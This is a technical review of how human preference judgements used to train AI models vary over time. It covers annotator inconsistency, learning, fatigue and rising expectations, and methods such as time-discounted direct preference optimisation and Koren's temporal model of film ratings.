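In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often barely correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this work to AI training data, describe the answers on some issues as essentially random. Converse argued that many people had no opinion but answered anyway. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. When a survey adds "I don't know" as an option, the spread of answers changes greatly.

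The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that even people who care about a question often have no ready-made answer to it, and construct a preference while answering from whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why someone can choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating, or why people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". An annotator comparing a careful answer with a friendly one might reasonably think mostly about accuracy on Monday and mostly about tone on Thursday, and so prefer a different answer each time.

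If an annotator has a non-attitude, their two answers should agree only at chance once they have forgotten the first, whether a week or a year has passed. If they construct a preference each time they are asked, agreement should be above chance, by an amount that depends on how similar the two situations are. Under either explanation, agreement should not keep falling with time unless the situation keeps changing.

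Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a dataset of live conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers to their own prompts on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person rated identical answers at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A stock reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
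| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the table doesn't show that 57% of PRISM's ratings, or even 57% of its repeated ratings, are non-attitudes. They also inferred each cause largely from the content. They put all 18 generic exchanges under "no real preference" because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about a greeting. That is a sensible reading, but nobody asked the annotators why their ratings differed.

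It's also unclear how much time passed between the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as separate occasions, but some of the prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "Do you want to change the topic?" in a discussion of slavery. Few people would have the same conversation twice and get a word-for-word identical reply. PRISM collected ratings of more than one answer to the same prompt, so in some of these cases the person may have seen the identical answers together. Someone asked to rate two identical answers might rate them differently just because the task seems to require it.

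The paper's broader count is harder to interpret. Of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart. But in 71 of those 136 pairs, the prompts or the answers differed, so the person may have had a good reason to rate them differently.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows how much wording can matter. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. However, nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of these differences may be ordinary inconsistency.

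Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tend to be more lenient. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the limits of the scale could produce this pattern. An annotator who rates every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can't give two of them ratings 15 points apart, while one who rates them around 60 easily can. Removing annotators who appear inconsistent might then mean removing the lenient ones.

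Preferences can also depend on whether people read an answer or hear it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to rate pairs of AI answers as text or as synthetic speech. About nine people rated each answer in each format. The readers' and listeners' average ratings favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts. Different panels would disagree on some close calls even if they used the same format, but the format's effect varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain. In their written reasons, listeners more often used words like "user" and "help", and readers more often wrote about "detail". This is consistent with people building their preferences from whatever the situation makes prominent.

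### Choices people don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In four of each participant's trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

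These people may have had a preference even though they didn't report the swap. The page showed only one answer, without its original A or B label, so to notice the swap they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described the trick afterwards. The answers may also have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

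The experiment also didn't ask people to choose again. Someone might defend the answer they didn't choose when it appears alone, and still pick their original answer when they see both. In earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes, which the paper cites, people whose choices the experimenters had secretly reversed sometimes carried the reversal into later choices. If the same happens with AI answers, showing annotators an incorrect record of their past choice could change their next choice.

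### Variable choices can still be preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations does prefer A, if only weakly, and that training on such choices can be defensible. They object that the same variability could come from someone who has no preference, or whose choices follow irrelevant features such as the order of the answers.

A few repeats aren't enough to tell whether a person prefers one answer or is choosing at random. Someone who picks A 75% of the time will give the same answer four times in a row 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for someone who chooses at random. Researchers would need many repeats of one item or, more realistically, repeats of many similar items. Order effects are easier to find, because researchers can swap the answers and see whether the choice changes. Broukhim and colleagues presented answers one after the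 other in a varying order, and found that people favoured whichever came second.

The harm from an unreliable label also depends on whether it is a comparison or a rating. If people choose at random between two equally good greetings, a reward model trained on their choices will on average learn, correctly, that the greetings are equal. A low rating, such as 10, for a good greeting is more harmful because a model trained on it may learn that the greeting is bad.

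### Learning the task

Annotators have seen little of the material when they give their first labels. After a few hundred items, they have a better idea of what a typical answer looks like and which differences matter to them. If this learning causes their judgements to change, the changes should be in a consistent direction, happen mostly early on, and depend on the number of items judged rather than the number of days passed.

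The before-and-after study by Markiewicz and colleagues, in which 25 annotators relabelled the same dialogues after two weeks of practice, shows some of these signs. When annotators changed a label, they often moved from a vague technique to a more concrete one. For example, they replaced "liking" with "labeling" 15 times and "gratitude" with "give to take" 10 times. Their average confidence rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and their average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes.

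The experts also noticed more in the second round. On average, the psychologists and communication experts listed 2.3 possible consequences of giving in to the influence in the first round and 3.3 in the second, while the teachers, parents and teenagers went from 2.4 to 2.5. Yet the experts were more consistent in naming the techniques. They seem to have learned mostly by adding observations, which a measure of repeat agreement would still count as a change.

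Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, only rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which isn't statistically significant. The experts' agreement rose slightly more, from 0.383 to 0.405. Agreement should have increased more if annotators were all learning to apply the same definitions correctly. Each annotator may instead have settled on a clearer but partly personal reading of the definitions. In interviews, one annotator said the later texts felt more ambiguous, and some couldn't fully explain why they had changed their labels.

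Practice may not be the only cause. The organisers held a session after the first round to answer questions, so some of the changes could come from their explanations. Annotators also reported a heavier workload after the final round and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as typical of learners who have become more aware of their mistakes, but fatigue might well explain it too.

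People can usually revise their criteria more freely when labelling preferences, because no list of definitions can determine which answer someone likes. For example, an annotator might favour confident answers at first, then start checking facts after finding that a few of those answers were wrong. Similar revisions may explain why some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.

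To separate learning from elapsed time, a researcher could have annotators judge 50 comparisons, then 500 others, and then the original 50 again. Half the annotators would finish within a week, and the other half would spread the same work over two months. If learning is the cause, both groups' judgements should change by about the same amount. If the slower group's judgements change more, time itself or something that happened during it must matter.

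### Attention and fatigue

People may also judge differently because they are tired, bored or rushed. Unlike the effects of learning, these effects should reverse after a rest. Two judgements made a month apart, both when the person is rested, might therefore agree better than two made at the start and end of one long day.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes what looks like a severe case. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The paper's version of kappa sets chance agreement by the number of available labels, so with five labels, two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first of these batches and 68% in the seventh.

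The paper considers whether the students had begun to label on autopilot. Their runs of identical consecutive labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. But runs this long don't require inattention. If the tweets are in random order, the expected average is:

average run length = 1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is the share of tweets with each label. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so a perfectly attentive annotator would have an average run of about 1.6. If the share of positive tweets fell to 5% in a later batch and the rest were split evenly, the average would be over 1.8.

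Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
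|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

In the table, agreement on a tweet's label drops by 18 points as soon as the gap between labels exceeds a minute, then stays the same for gaps of up to a day. The paper suggests that students who label a tweet at nearly the same moment have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because energy and interpretation would have to change a great deal within an hour and then hardly at all until the next day.

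A more likely explanation is that the students sometimes worked together. Each tweet took 9 to 20 seconds to label, so three people could label the same tweet within a minute only if they started together and stayed within a few tweets of each other. The students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, but only 120 tweets had gaps of between one minute and an hour. If they had just happened to work on the same afternoon, far more gaps should have fallen in that range.

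According to the paper, the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but they could still have talked to each other. There's no direct evidence that they did. The timestamps are public, so other researchers could check whether one student's labels regularly came a few seconds after another's.

If the students did confer, the end of their joint sessions could account for most of the fall in agreement. Suppose they labelled 80% of the first batch within a minute of each other and none of the last. Using the table's kappas for gaps of under a minute and over a day, agreement would fall from about 0.91 to 0.65 even if nobody became less attentive. The average gap did grow, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, which ran until the end of the semester.

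Broukhim and colleagues found no sign of fatigue over a shorter period. Each participant rated 20 pairs of answers, which took about 26 minutes for text and 45 for audio at the average pace. People got faster as they went, especially with text, but their average ratings stayed the same. The researchers conclude that people became more efficient without putting in less effort, and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

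The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because tired participants could have rated answers more randomly without changing the average. The only attention check came at the beginning, and nobody rated the same answer twice. A better test would repeat a few early pairs near the end of the session. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about ten weeks of labelling around university deadlines.

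### Strain as a source of bias

A mood that many annotators share might not cancel out over many labels the way random lapses of attention mostly do. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, but they have no direct evidence that this has happened. They base the hypothesis partly on reports of distress among content moderators, who see violent or abusive material and often work for contractors similar to those that employ annotators.

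They model the effect with a simple formula:

observed preference rate = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share of judgements that would favour an answer if no annotators were under strain, f is the fraction of labels from annotators under strain, and δ is how far strain shifts their choices. If 20% of labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, a preference rate of 50% becomes 53%.

Shared conditions also mean that a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. With N annotators in groups of n, and a correlation of ρ between the judgements of people in the same group, the equivalent number of independent annotators is:

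N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is about 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured the correlation for preference labels, so this figure is only an illustration.

If the hypothesis is right, an annotator's preference for comforting answers should grow as they see more distressing material. It should grow mainly on emotional prompts, and annotators who work under the same conditions should shift at around the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable once researchers had accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

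Companies rarely release the records needed to check this, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing finished models instead. The audit would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how soon each answer offers validation. A pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model. This would test whether the measurements work, but it couldn't show that strained annotators caused any pattern it found. Many other things could make a model more comforting, including a deliberate decision by its developer.

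An experiment with annotators would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to label distressing or neutral material, with proper safeguards, and then have everyone judge the same comparisons. Repeating those comparisons after a break would show whether any shift in their judgements disappears.

### Exposure to better outputs

A judgement can also change because the person has come across something better. The clearest evidence comes from synthetic speech, where listeners commonly rate how natural a voice sounds on a five-point scale and researchers report the average as a mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners re-rate some of the best systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in the competition.

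The recordings were old, so the systems hadn't got worse. Listeners may have rated them lower because years of hearing better synthetic voices had raised their expectations before the test, or because the modern voices in the test made the old ones sound worse by comparison.

There is good evidence that a voice's rating depends on the other voices in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, describe how listeners tend to use the whole scale regardless of how good the samples are. If listeners space five voices evenly from 1 to 5, the second best gets a 4. If the test then includes two better voices, the same voice is fourth of seven and gets a 3, although no listener's hearing, taste or long-term expectations have changed.

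Le Maguer, King and Harte later ran four experiments based on the 2013 competition. ADAPT, the research centre behind the work, reports in its summary *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* that the presence of both better and worse systems affected the scores. This is evidence that the other voices in a test influence a voice's score, but listeners' expectations may also have changed. Researchers could check for that change by playing today's listeners only the voices from the original test. If scores still dropped, modern voices in the same session couldn't be the cause, though differences between the two groups of listeners might be.

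The same thing could happen to ratings of chatbot answers. An answer that earned 80 out of 100 two years ago might earn 60 today because annotators now expect more. If everyday use of AI has raised people's expectations, annotators new to the task should also rate the old answer lower. If learning the task is the cause, only experienced annotators should rate it lower. If the drop comes from the other answers in the session, it should shrink when the old answer is shown with others from its own time.

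Rising expectations would make ratings fall as fast as outputs improve, rather than at a fixed monthly rate. Ratings might not change in a year with little progress, but one impressive new model could lower them within weeks.

Choices between two old answers should be less affected than scores, as with any general change in leniency. In reruns of other speech competitions, old systems mostly kept their order even where their scores had dropped. But some choices could flip if exposure also changes what people value. For example, annotators who once rewarded fluency might come to take it for granted and care more about accuracy.

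## Training models on preference labels of different ages

Conflicting labels harm a reward model in different ways, depending on whether people were inconsistent or their standards moved.

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which gives A a lead of 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If lapses of attention reverse one choice in ten, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons still ranks A first, but with a lead of only 1.05. Collecting more labels with the same error rate won't correct the lead. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the original 80% by calculating (0.74 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.80.

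Now suppose annotators make no such mistakes but lose patience with long answers. Last year they chose A, the longer answer, over B 80% of the time, and this year they choose it 30% of the time. With 500 labels from each year, A wins 55% of the comparisons overall, so the reward model scores it 0.20 higher than B, although today's annotators prefer B 70% of the time.

A group that had been split 55 to 45 all along would produce the same reward model, so we can tell the two cases apart only by the dates of the labels. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting labels if people have changed their minds, and noise-robust training if their answers vary at random. But they concede that it is hard to tell why any one person's answers changed, even in a study like theirs, where prediction errors rose on later choices.

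### Scores that depend on the date

The obvious repair is to let each answer's score change over time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = s(r_A(t) − r_B(t))

Statisticians call this a dynamic Bradley–Terry model. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces it to a 1994 analysis of sports results by Fahrmeir and Tutz and notes that the Glicko rating system uses a version of it.

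Monthly scores are harder to estimate because there are far more of them. A thousand answers over 24 months have 24,000 scores, so the model needs some assumption about how scores change. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) notes that much of the earlier work assumes gradual change, and looks for sudden changes instead. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) tries to assume as little as possible about how scores change.

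Methods designed around sport also fit preference datasets poorly. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* and *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) both assume that the comparisons of each pair are spread evenly over the whole period. That may suit football teams that meet every season, but annotators usually judge a pair of chatbot answers only once.

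A simpler option is to estimate only today's scores and count recent comparisons more heavily.

### Non-stationary direct preference optimisation

Son and colleagues apply this idea to direct preference optimization. With no reward model to supply scores, the ordinary method uses the chat model's own probabilities:

r(y) = τ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model assigns to it. An answer's score rises as training makes the answer more likely. The constant τ controls how far the model has to move to express a given preference.

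In the non-stationary version, the true score also depends on the date, so each date has its own best chat model. The developer only wants the latest one. The method therefore trains a single model and treats older labels as progressively weaker evidence about what people want now. If a label has age a, counted in periods from the newest batch, its weight is g^a, where g is a number between 0 and 1:

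loss = −Σ g^a × log s(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The newest labels have a weight of 1. With g = 0.95, labels one period old have a weight of 0.95 and labels ten periods old 0.60. Setting g to 1 gives all labels equal weight, as in the ordinary method.

Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret, which is how much expected reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for current preferences. The proof covers a simplified class of models and requires some labels from every period. It makes no assumption about the path that preferences take, but it does assume a known limit, B, on the total distance they travel. The bound holds when:

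g = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where d is the number of features that describe an answer and T is the number of periods. If B is zero, g is 1 and nothing is discounted. In one of their simulations, eight feature weights move a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 periods, so the formula gives a g of about 0.94.

With n labels and total drift B, the regret is at most of the order of d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual guarantees for fixed preferences. The bound shrinks only if the total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of labels. If preferences drift and labels arrive at steady rates, the bound gets worse over time. The method might still work in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

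The need to know B is awkward, because working out how far preferences have moved is already much of the problem. *ANACONDA*, by Kleine Buening and Saha, avoids a similar requirement. Its algorithm has a guarantee that depends on how often the overall favourite changes, but the developer doesn't have to supply that number in advance. However, the algorithm chooses which comparisons to request as it runs, which is impossible with a finished dataset.

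### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of data, and created the drift themselves in all of them.

| Data | Earlier labels follow | Later labels follow |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices | One set of feature weights | A different set, after a gradual change |
| Survey questions on global issues | Answers from the United States | Answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil |
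| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers) | A reward model called PairRM | A reward model called ArmoRM |
| Helpful–Harmless (chatbot answers) | A score for helpfulness | A score for safety |

For both sets of chatbot answers, the researchers gave each comparison a random date from 1 to 100 and labelled it by the standard that applied on that date. The survey data recorded human opinions, but its drift was a shift from one country's answers to another's. None of the drift came from people judging the same material twice.

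Discounting helped under these conditions. On the survey questions, the discounted models predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for models trained the ordinary way. The gap was as large as 20 points when the standard changed suddenly and close to the end of the dataset. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the pattern itself, made no meaningful difference.

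The changes were much larger than any found in repeat studies of people. In the UltraFeedback tests, the two standards disagreed on 50% to 100% of the training pairs, and discounting gave no clear advantage when they disagreed on 70% or fewer. In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators changed 26% of their labels, and much of that was probably inconsistency.

For the Helpful–Harmless data, the researchers also calculated g from the date when they switched the standard. For example, a switch at step 81 of 100 gives a g of about 0.76. A developer with real labels wouldn't know that date, but the exact value may not matter much, because every g from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy in the artificial data.

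Simulated drift is still common in newer work. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalised review summaries, simulates a user whose interest shifts linearly from one aspect of a product to another. The system lags behind this shift because it receives feedback only after each summary.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that discounting every label equally is wasteful even when preferences drift. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares about accuracy, so their old labels are still good evidence of that preference. The system predicts how a user will rate an answer and compares its prediction with the actual rating. If the error is larger than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about how the user values that answer's features and tries more answers that share them. Its confidence about other features stays the same.

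In a test on PRISM's chatbot ratings with simulated changes in preference, selective forgetting scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all past ratings or keep only a recent window. But an inconsistent rating can produce an unexpectedly large error just as a real change in preference can. The system's trigger fired in about 40% of interactions, and a trigger with its threshold at the user's average error would fire often even if every error were random.

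### What discounting costs

With g = 0.95, a label's weight halves every ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) = 13.5 periods, which is about three months if a period is a week and more than a year if it is a month.

Discounting also reduces the amount of information in the dataset. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise estimate:

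effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For a long dataset with the same number of labels in each period, this comes to (1 + g) / (1 − g) periods' worth of labels.

| g | Periods until the weight halves | Effective size, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 39 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 19 |
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 9 |

At g = 0.95, ten years of labels give a developer the same precision as 39 periods of labels, and collecting for another ten years won't increase it.

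If people's preferences have really changed, this drawback may be acceptable. In the earlier example, the share choosing the longer answer falls from 80% to 30%. If that happens suddenly after 100 periods of labelling, a reward model trained with equal weights keeps favouring the longer answer for another 150 periods, until labels from before the change make up less than 40% of the total. With g = 0.95, it switches to the shorter answer after about 18 periods.

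If people were inconsistent but their preferences hadn't changed, old labels are as good as new ones and discounting only adds noise, which matters most when preferences are closely divided. Suppose annotators have always preferred A-type answers 55% of the time, and a developer collects ten comparisons in each of 100 periods. With equal weights, the chance that B-type answers come out ahead by luck is less than 0.1%. With g = 0.95, the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 385 equally weighted ones, and the chance rises to 2.4%.

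Son and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary training when preferences didn't change. This may not show that discounting older labels is harmless when people provide the labels, because the labels in that test came from a reward model, which scores the same answer identically every time. Unless the researchers added noise, the test left out the human inconsistency that makes a large sample valuable.

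How much past data to use depends on how fast preferences change. *BECON* (2026), a paper on systems that infer a user's changing priorities from past behaviour, finds that with a history of L steps, the error from noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, while the error from outdated evidence grows roughly in proportion to L times the rate of drift. The total error is smallest when L is proportional to the rate of drift raised to the power −2/3. If preferences drift eight times more slowly, the best history is four times as long, and if they don't drift at all, it is best to use the whole history.

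A developer therefore needs a measured rate of drift to choose g sensibly, but hardly anyone has measured it for preference labels. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, weight training data in general by its age and set the half-life by subject: about 1.4 years for current events, 7 years for fast-moving machine-learning research and 700 years for mathematics. These are plausible guesses about how long knowledge stays relevant, but they don't cover how long someone's taste in chatbot answers lasts.

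Meta's experience with its character chatbots suggests that giving old and new labels equal weight can work. Nie and colleagues trained their reward models this way, and the December model still did equally well on old and new labels. For each update, however, Meta used the latest user traffic to rebuild the set of high-scoring answers on which it trained the chat model.

### Koren's film ratings

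The best evidence against discounting older labels comes from real people and predates chatbots. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analysed more than 100 million dated film ratings given by about half a million Netflix customers between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. The task was to predict each customer's later ratings from their earlier ones.

Koren tried many rates of exponential decay with two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the decay became weaker, and were best with no decay. Old ratings were still useful even though customers' habits had changed. In early 2004, for example, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to over 3.6. But many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped to show which films appeal to the same people. If someone loved two thrillers in the same week of 2001, that is evidence that the films are alike,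 even if that person no longer likes thrillers.

Koren therefore kept every rating at full weight and modelled the changes directly:

predicted rating = μ + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

Here μ is the overall average rating, b_u(t) is how generous user u is at time t, and b_i(t) is how popular film i is at that time. The last term measures how well the film suits the user. It multiplies each of the film's traits by the user's current taste for that trait and adds up the results. If the average is 3.7 stars, the film is rated 0.5 stars above average and the user rates films 0.3 stars below average, the prediction is 3.9 stars before adding the last term.

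Films' popularity changes slowly, so Koren gave each film a separate offset for each period of about ten weeks. Each user's offset combined a gradual trend with an adjustment for each day the user rated something. The table shows the prediction error, in stars, as Koren added each kind of change to a version of the model without the taste term.

| Offsets in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed for films and users | 0.9799 |
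| Films' offsets move | 0.9771 |
| Users' offsets also follow a trend | 0.9731 |
| Users also have an offset for each day | 0.9605 |

Most of the improvement came from the daily offsets. They may reflect a user's mood, the influence of other films rated that day, or a different member of the household using the account. In this report's terms, these offsets are closer to inconsistency than to drift. Generous ratings on one evening are little help in predicting next month's ratings, but modelling the daily offset keeps them from distorting the estimate of the user's normal standard.

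When Koren also let tastes change, a model with ten traits per film had an error of 0.8971, compared with 0.9131 for a comparable model that kept everything fixed over time. The changing model was also more accurate than a basic fixed model with 200 traits, which had an error of 0.9009.

Koren did give older ratings less influence on predictions in the second kind of model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films. The model learned how quickly that influence faded for each user. But errors on old and new ratings still counted equally in training. A label from 2001 may therefore be a poor guide to someone's taste in 2005 but still be useful for training the model.

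Film ratings differ from preference labels in ways that could change the result. Koren had few ratings from many of the users and wanted to predict each person's ratings, so discarding data was especially harmful. A company that has plenty of recent labels and only wants to know the average preference would lose less by discarding data.

### Which changes cancel in a comparison

Subtracting one predicted rating from another shows which parts of Koren's model matter when the same person compares two answers at the same time:

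lead of A over B = b_A(t) − b_B(t) + (q_A − q_B) · p_u(t)

The overall average and the user's generosity have disappeared, because they add the same amount to both answers.

| Change | Effect on the choice between A and B |
|---|---|
| An annotator grows more generous | Cancels |
| An annotator uses a wider range of the scale | The lead grows, but the order stays the same |
| One answer loses appeal, for example because its facts are out of date | Does not cancel |
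| An annotator cares less about a trait such as length | Does not cancel if A and B differ in that trait |
| An annotator increasingly favours whichever answer comes second | Does not cancel for one pair, but averages out if the order is random |

In Koren's table, users' moving offsets account for about 86% of the reduction in error. These offsets cancel when a user compares two items, so a developer who collects comparisons would gain less than Koren did from modelling them, and also has less drift to correct by discounting older labels.

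The offsets cancel only if both judgements are made at the same time. Some developers turn separate ratings into comparisons, and the offsets may then no longer cancel. Suppose an annotator gives response A 70 points in January and response B 74 in June, having become seven points more generous in between. The dataset will list B as the winner, although B would have scored only 67 in January.

For changes in taste, a developer could copy Koren's approach and give a moving weight to the few traits that people seem to have reconsidered:

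r_A(t) = r_A + w(t) × length_A

In the earlier example, the longer answer's lead fell from 1.39 to −0.85. If that answer is 300 words longer than the other, a drop in w of about 0.75 per 100 words would explain the change. The reward model could then apply that correction to every old comparison, and labels for pairs of equal length would keep their full value. Using a separate w for each month over two years adds only 24 numbers to the model. The approach fails if the developer picks the wrong traits, and it needs labels that differ in date but are otherwise comparable.

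### Automated judges

Developers can also replace some human labels with labels from an AI model, known as an automated judge. A judge calibrated to human labels from 2024 will keep applying the 2024 standard, like the evaluator that Zhang and colleagues tuned to one wave of scientists' ratings. This makes it useful for comparing outputs from different years, but it can't detect changes in people's preferences.

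Suppose an automated judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, and people later reverse their preference on 10% of pairs. If these reversals are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, its agreement with people falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, although the judge hasn't changed. Giving older labels less weight would not correct for this if the method used the date the judge produced each label. A label produced today would get full weight, even if the judge was calibrated on human judgements from two years ago. The method would need to use the date of those human judgements.

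Automated judges are not always consistent either. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models three times each with identical instructions and settings. On a set of conversations where the models had to pick the better of two chatbots or declare a tie, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Newer models may be more consistent, since the more recent models in the study generally did better.

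This variation is pure inconsistency, because nothing about the judge changed between runs. The judges generate their text partly at random, and turning that randomness off makes a judge give the same output every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning it off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points in a test of whether summaries matched their source articles. These losses were no bigger than the typical variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

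A judge that always gives the same verdict on identical text can still be unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how a reward model can reverse its ranking of two answers when they are reworded without changing their substance, even though people's preference between them stays the same. A majority vote reduces only random errors, so it doesn't help when the judge's standard is outdated.

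## When to ask for a judgement

Besides the interval between two judgements, the delay between experiencing something and first judging it also matters. An annotator who compares two answers on a screen hardly faces this delay, because both answers are still there to reread. But if a company asks users on Friday how helpful its chatbot was on Monday, they will have forgotten part of the conversation, but may also have found out whether the advice worked.

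### What people forget before they rate

Bollen, Graus and Willemsen studied the delay between watching a film and rating it in *Remembering the stars?* (2012). Graus and Willemsen later summarised the result in *Can Trailers Help to Alleviate Popularity Bias in Choice-Based Preference Elicitation?* (2016). Ratings given soon after watching a film tend to be more extreme than ratings of films watched longer ago. They attribute this to people forgetting what they would need to know to rate the film.

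On this account, delay doesn't simply push ratings up or down. It pulls them towards the middle, as in this illustrative model:

delayed rating = m + w × (r − m)

If r is the rating someone would have given straight after the film, m is their rating for a typical film, and w is the share of the difference between r and m that they remember, their later rating is m + w(r − m). When m is 3.5 stars and w is 0.7, a film they would have rated 5 stars gets 4.55, and one they would have rated 2 stars gets 2.45. The average rating could rise or fall, though it will probably fall if people mostly watch films they expect to like.

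The order of two films can change if the delays between watching and rating them differ. Someone who watched a 5-star film years ago and a 4.8-star film last night will rate the 4.8-star film higher. If they watched both equally long ago, the order stays the same but the choice becomes closer. In the Bradley–Terry formula, shrinking a lead from 2 to 1.4 lowers the chance of making the same choice twice from 79% to 68%, even though the person's taste hasn't changed.

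In everyday rating data, the same pattern could arise without any forgetting. People may rate the films they loved or hated soon after watching them and the others later. Randomly assigning people to rate a film after a day or a month would distinguish between the two explanations.

If a delay is unavoidable, it may help to refresh people's memory. Graus and Willemsen offered trailers to 39 people choosing films, but not to 50 others. In the later choices, people who actually watched trailers picked relatively less popular films, which could mean that they relied less on whatever came to mind first. But the two randomly assigned groups didn't differ, so people who like trailers may just have less mainstream tastes. A chatbot could similarly show users the old conversation again before asking about it.

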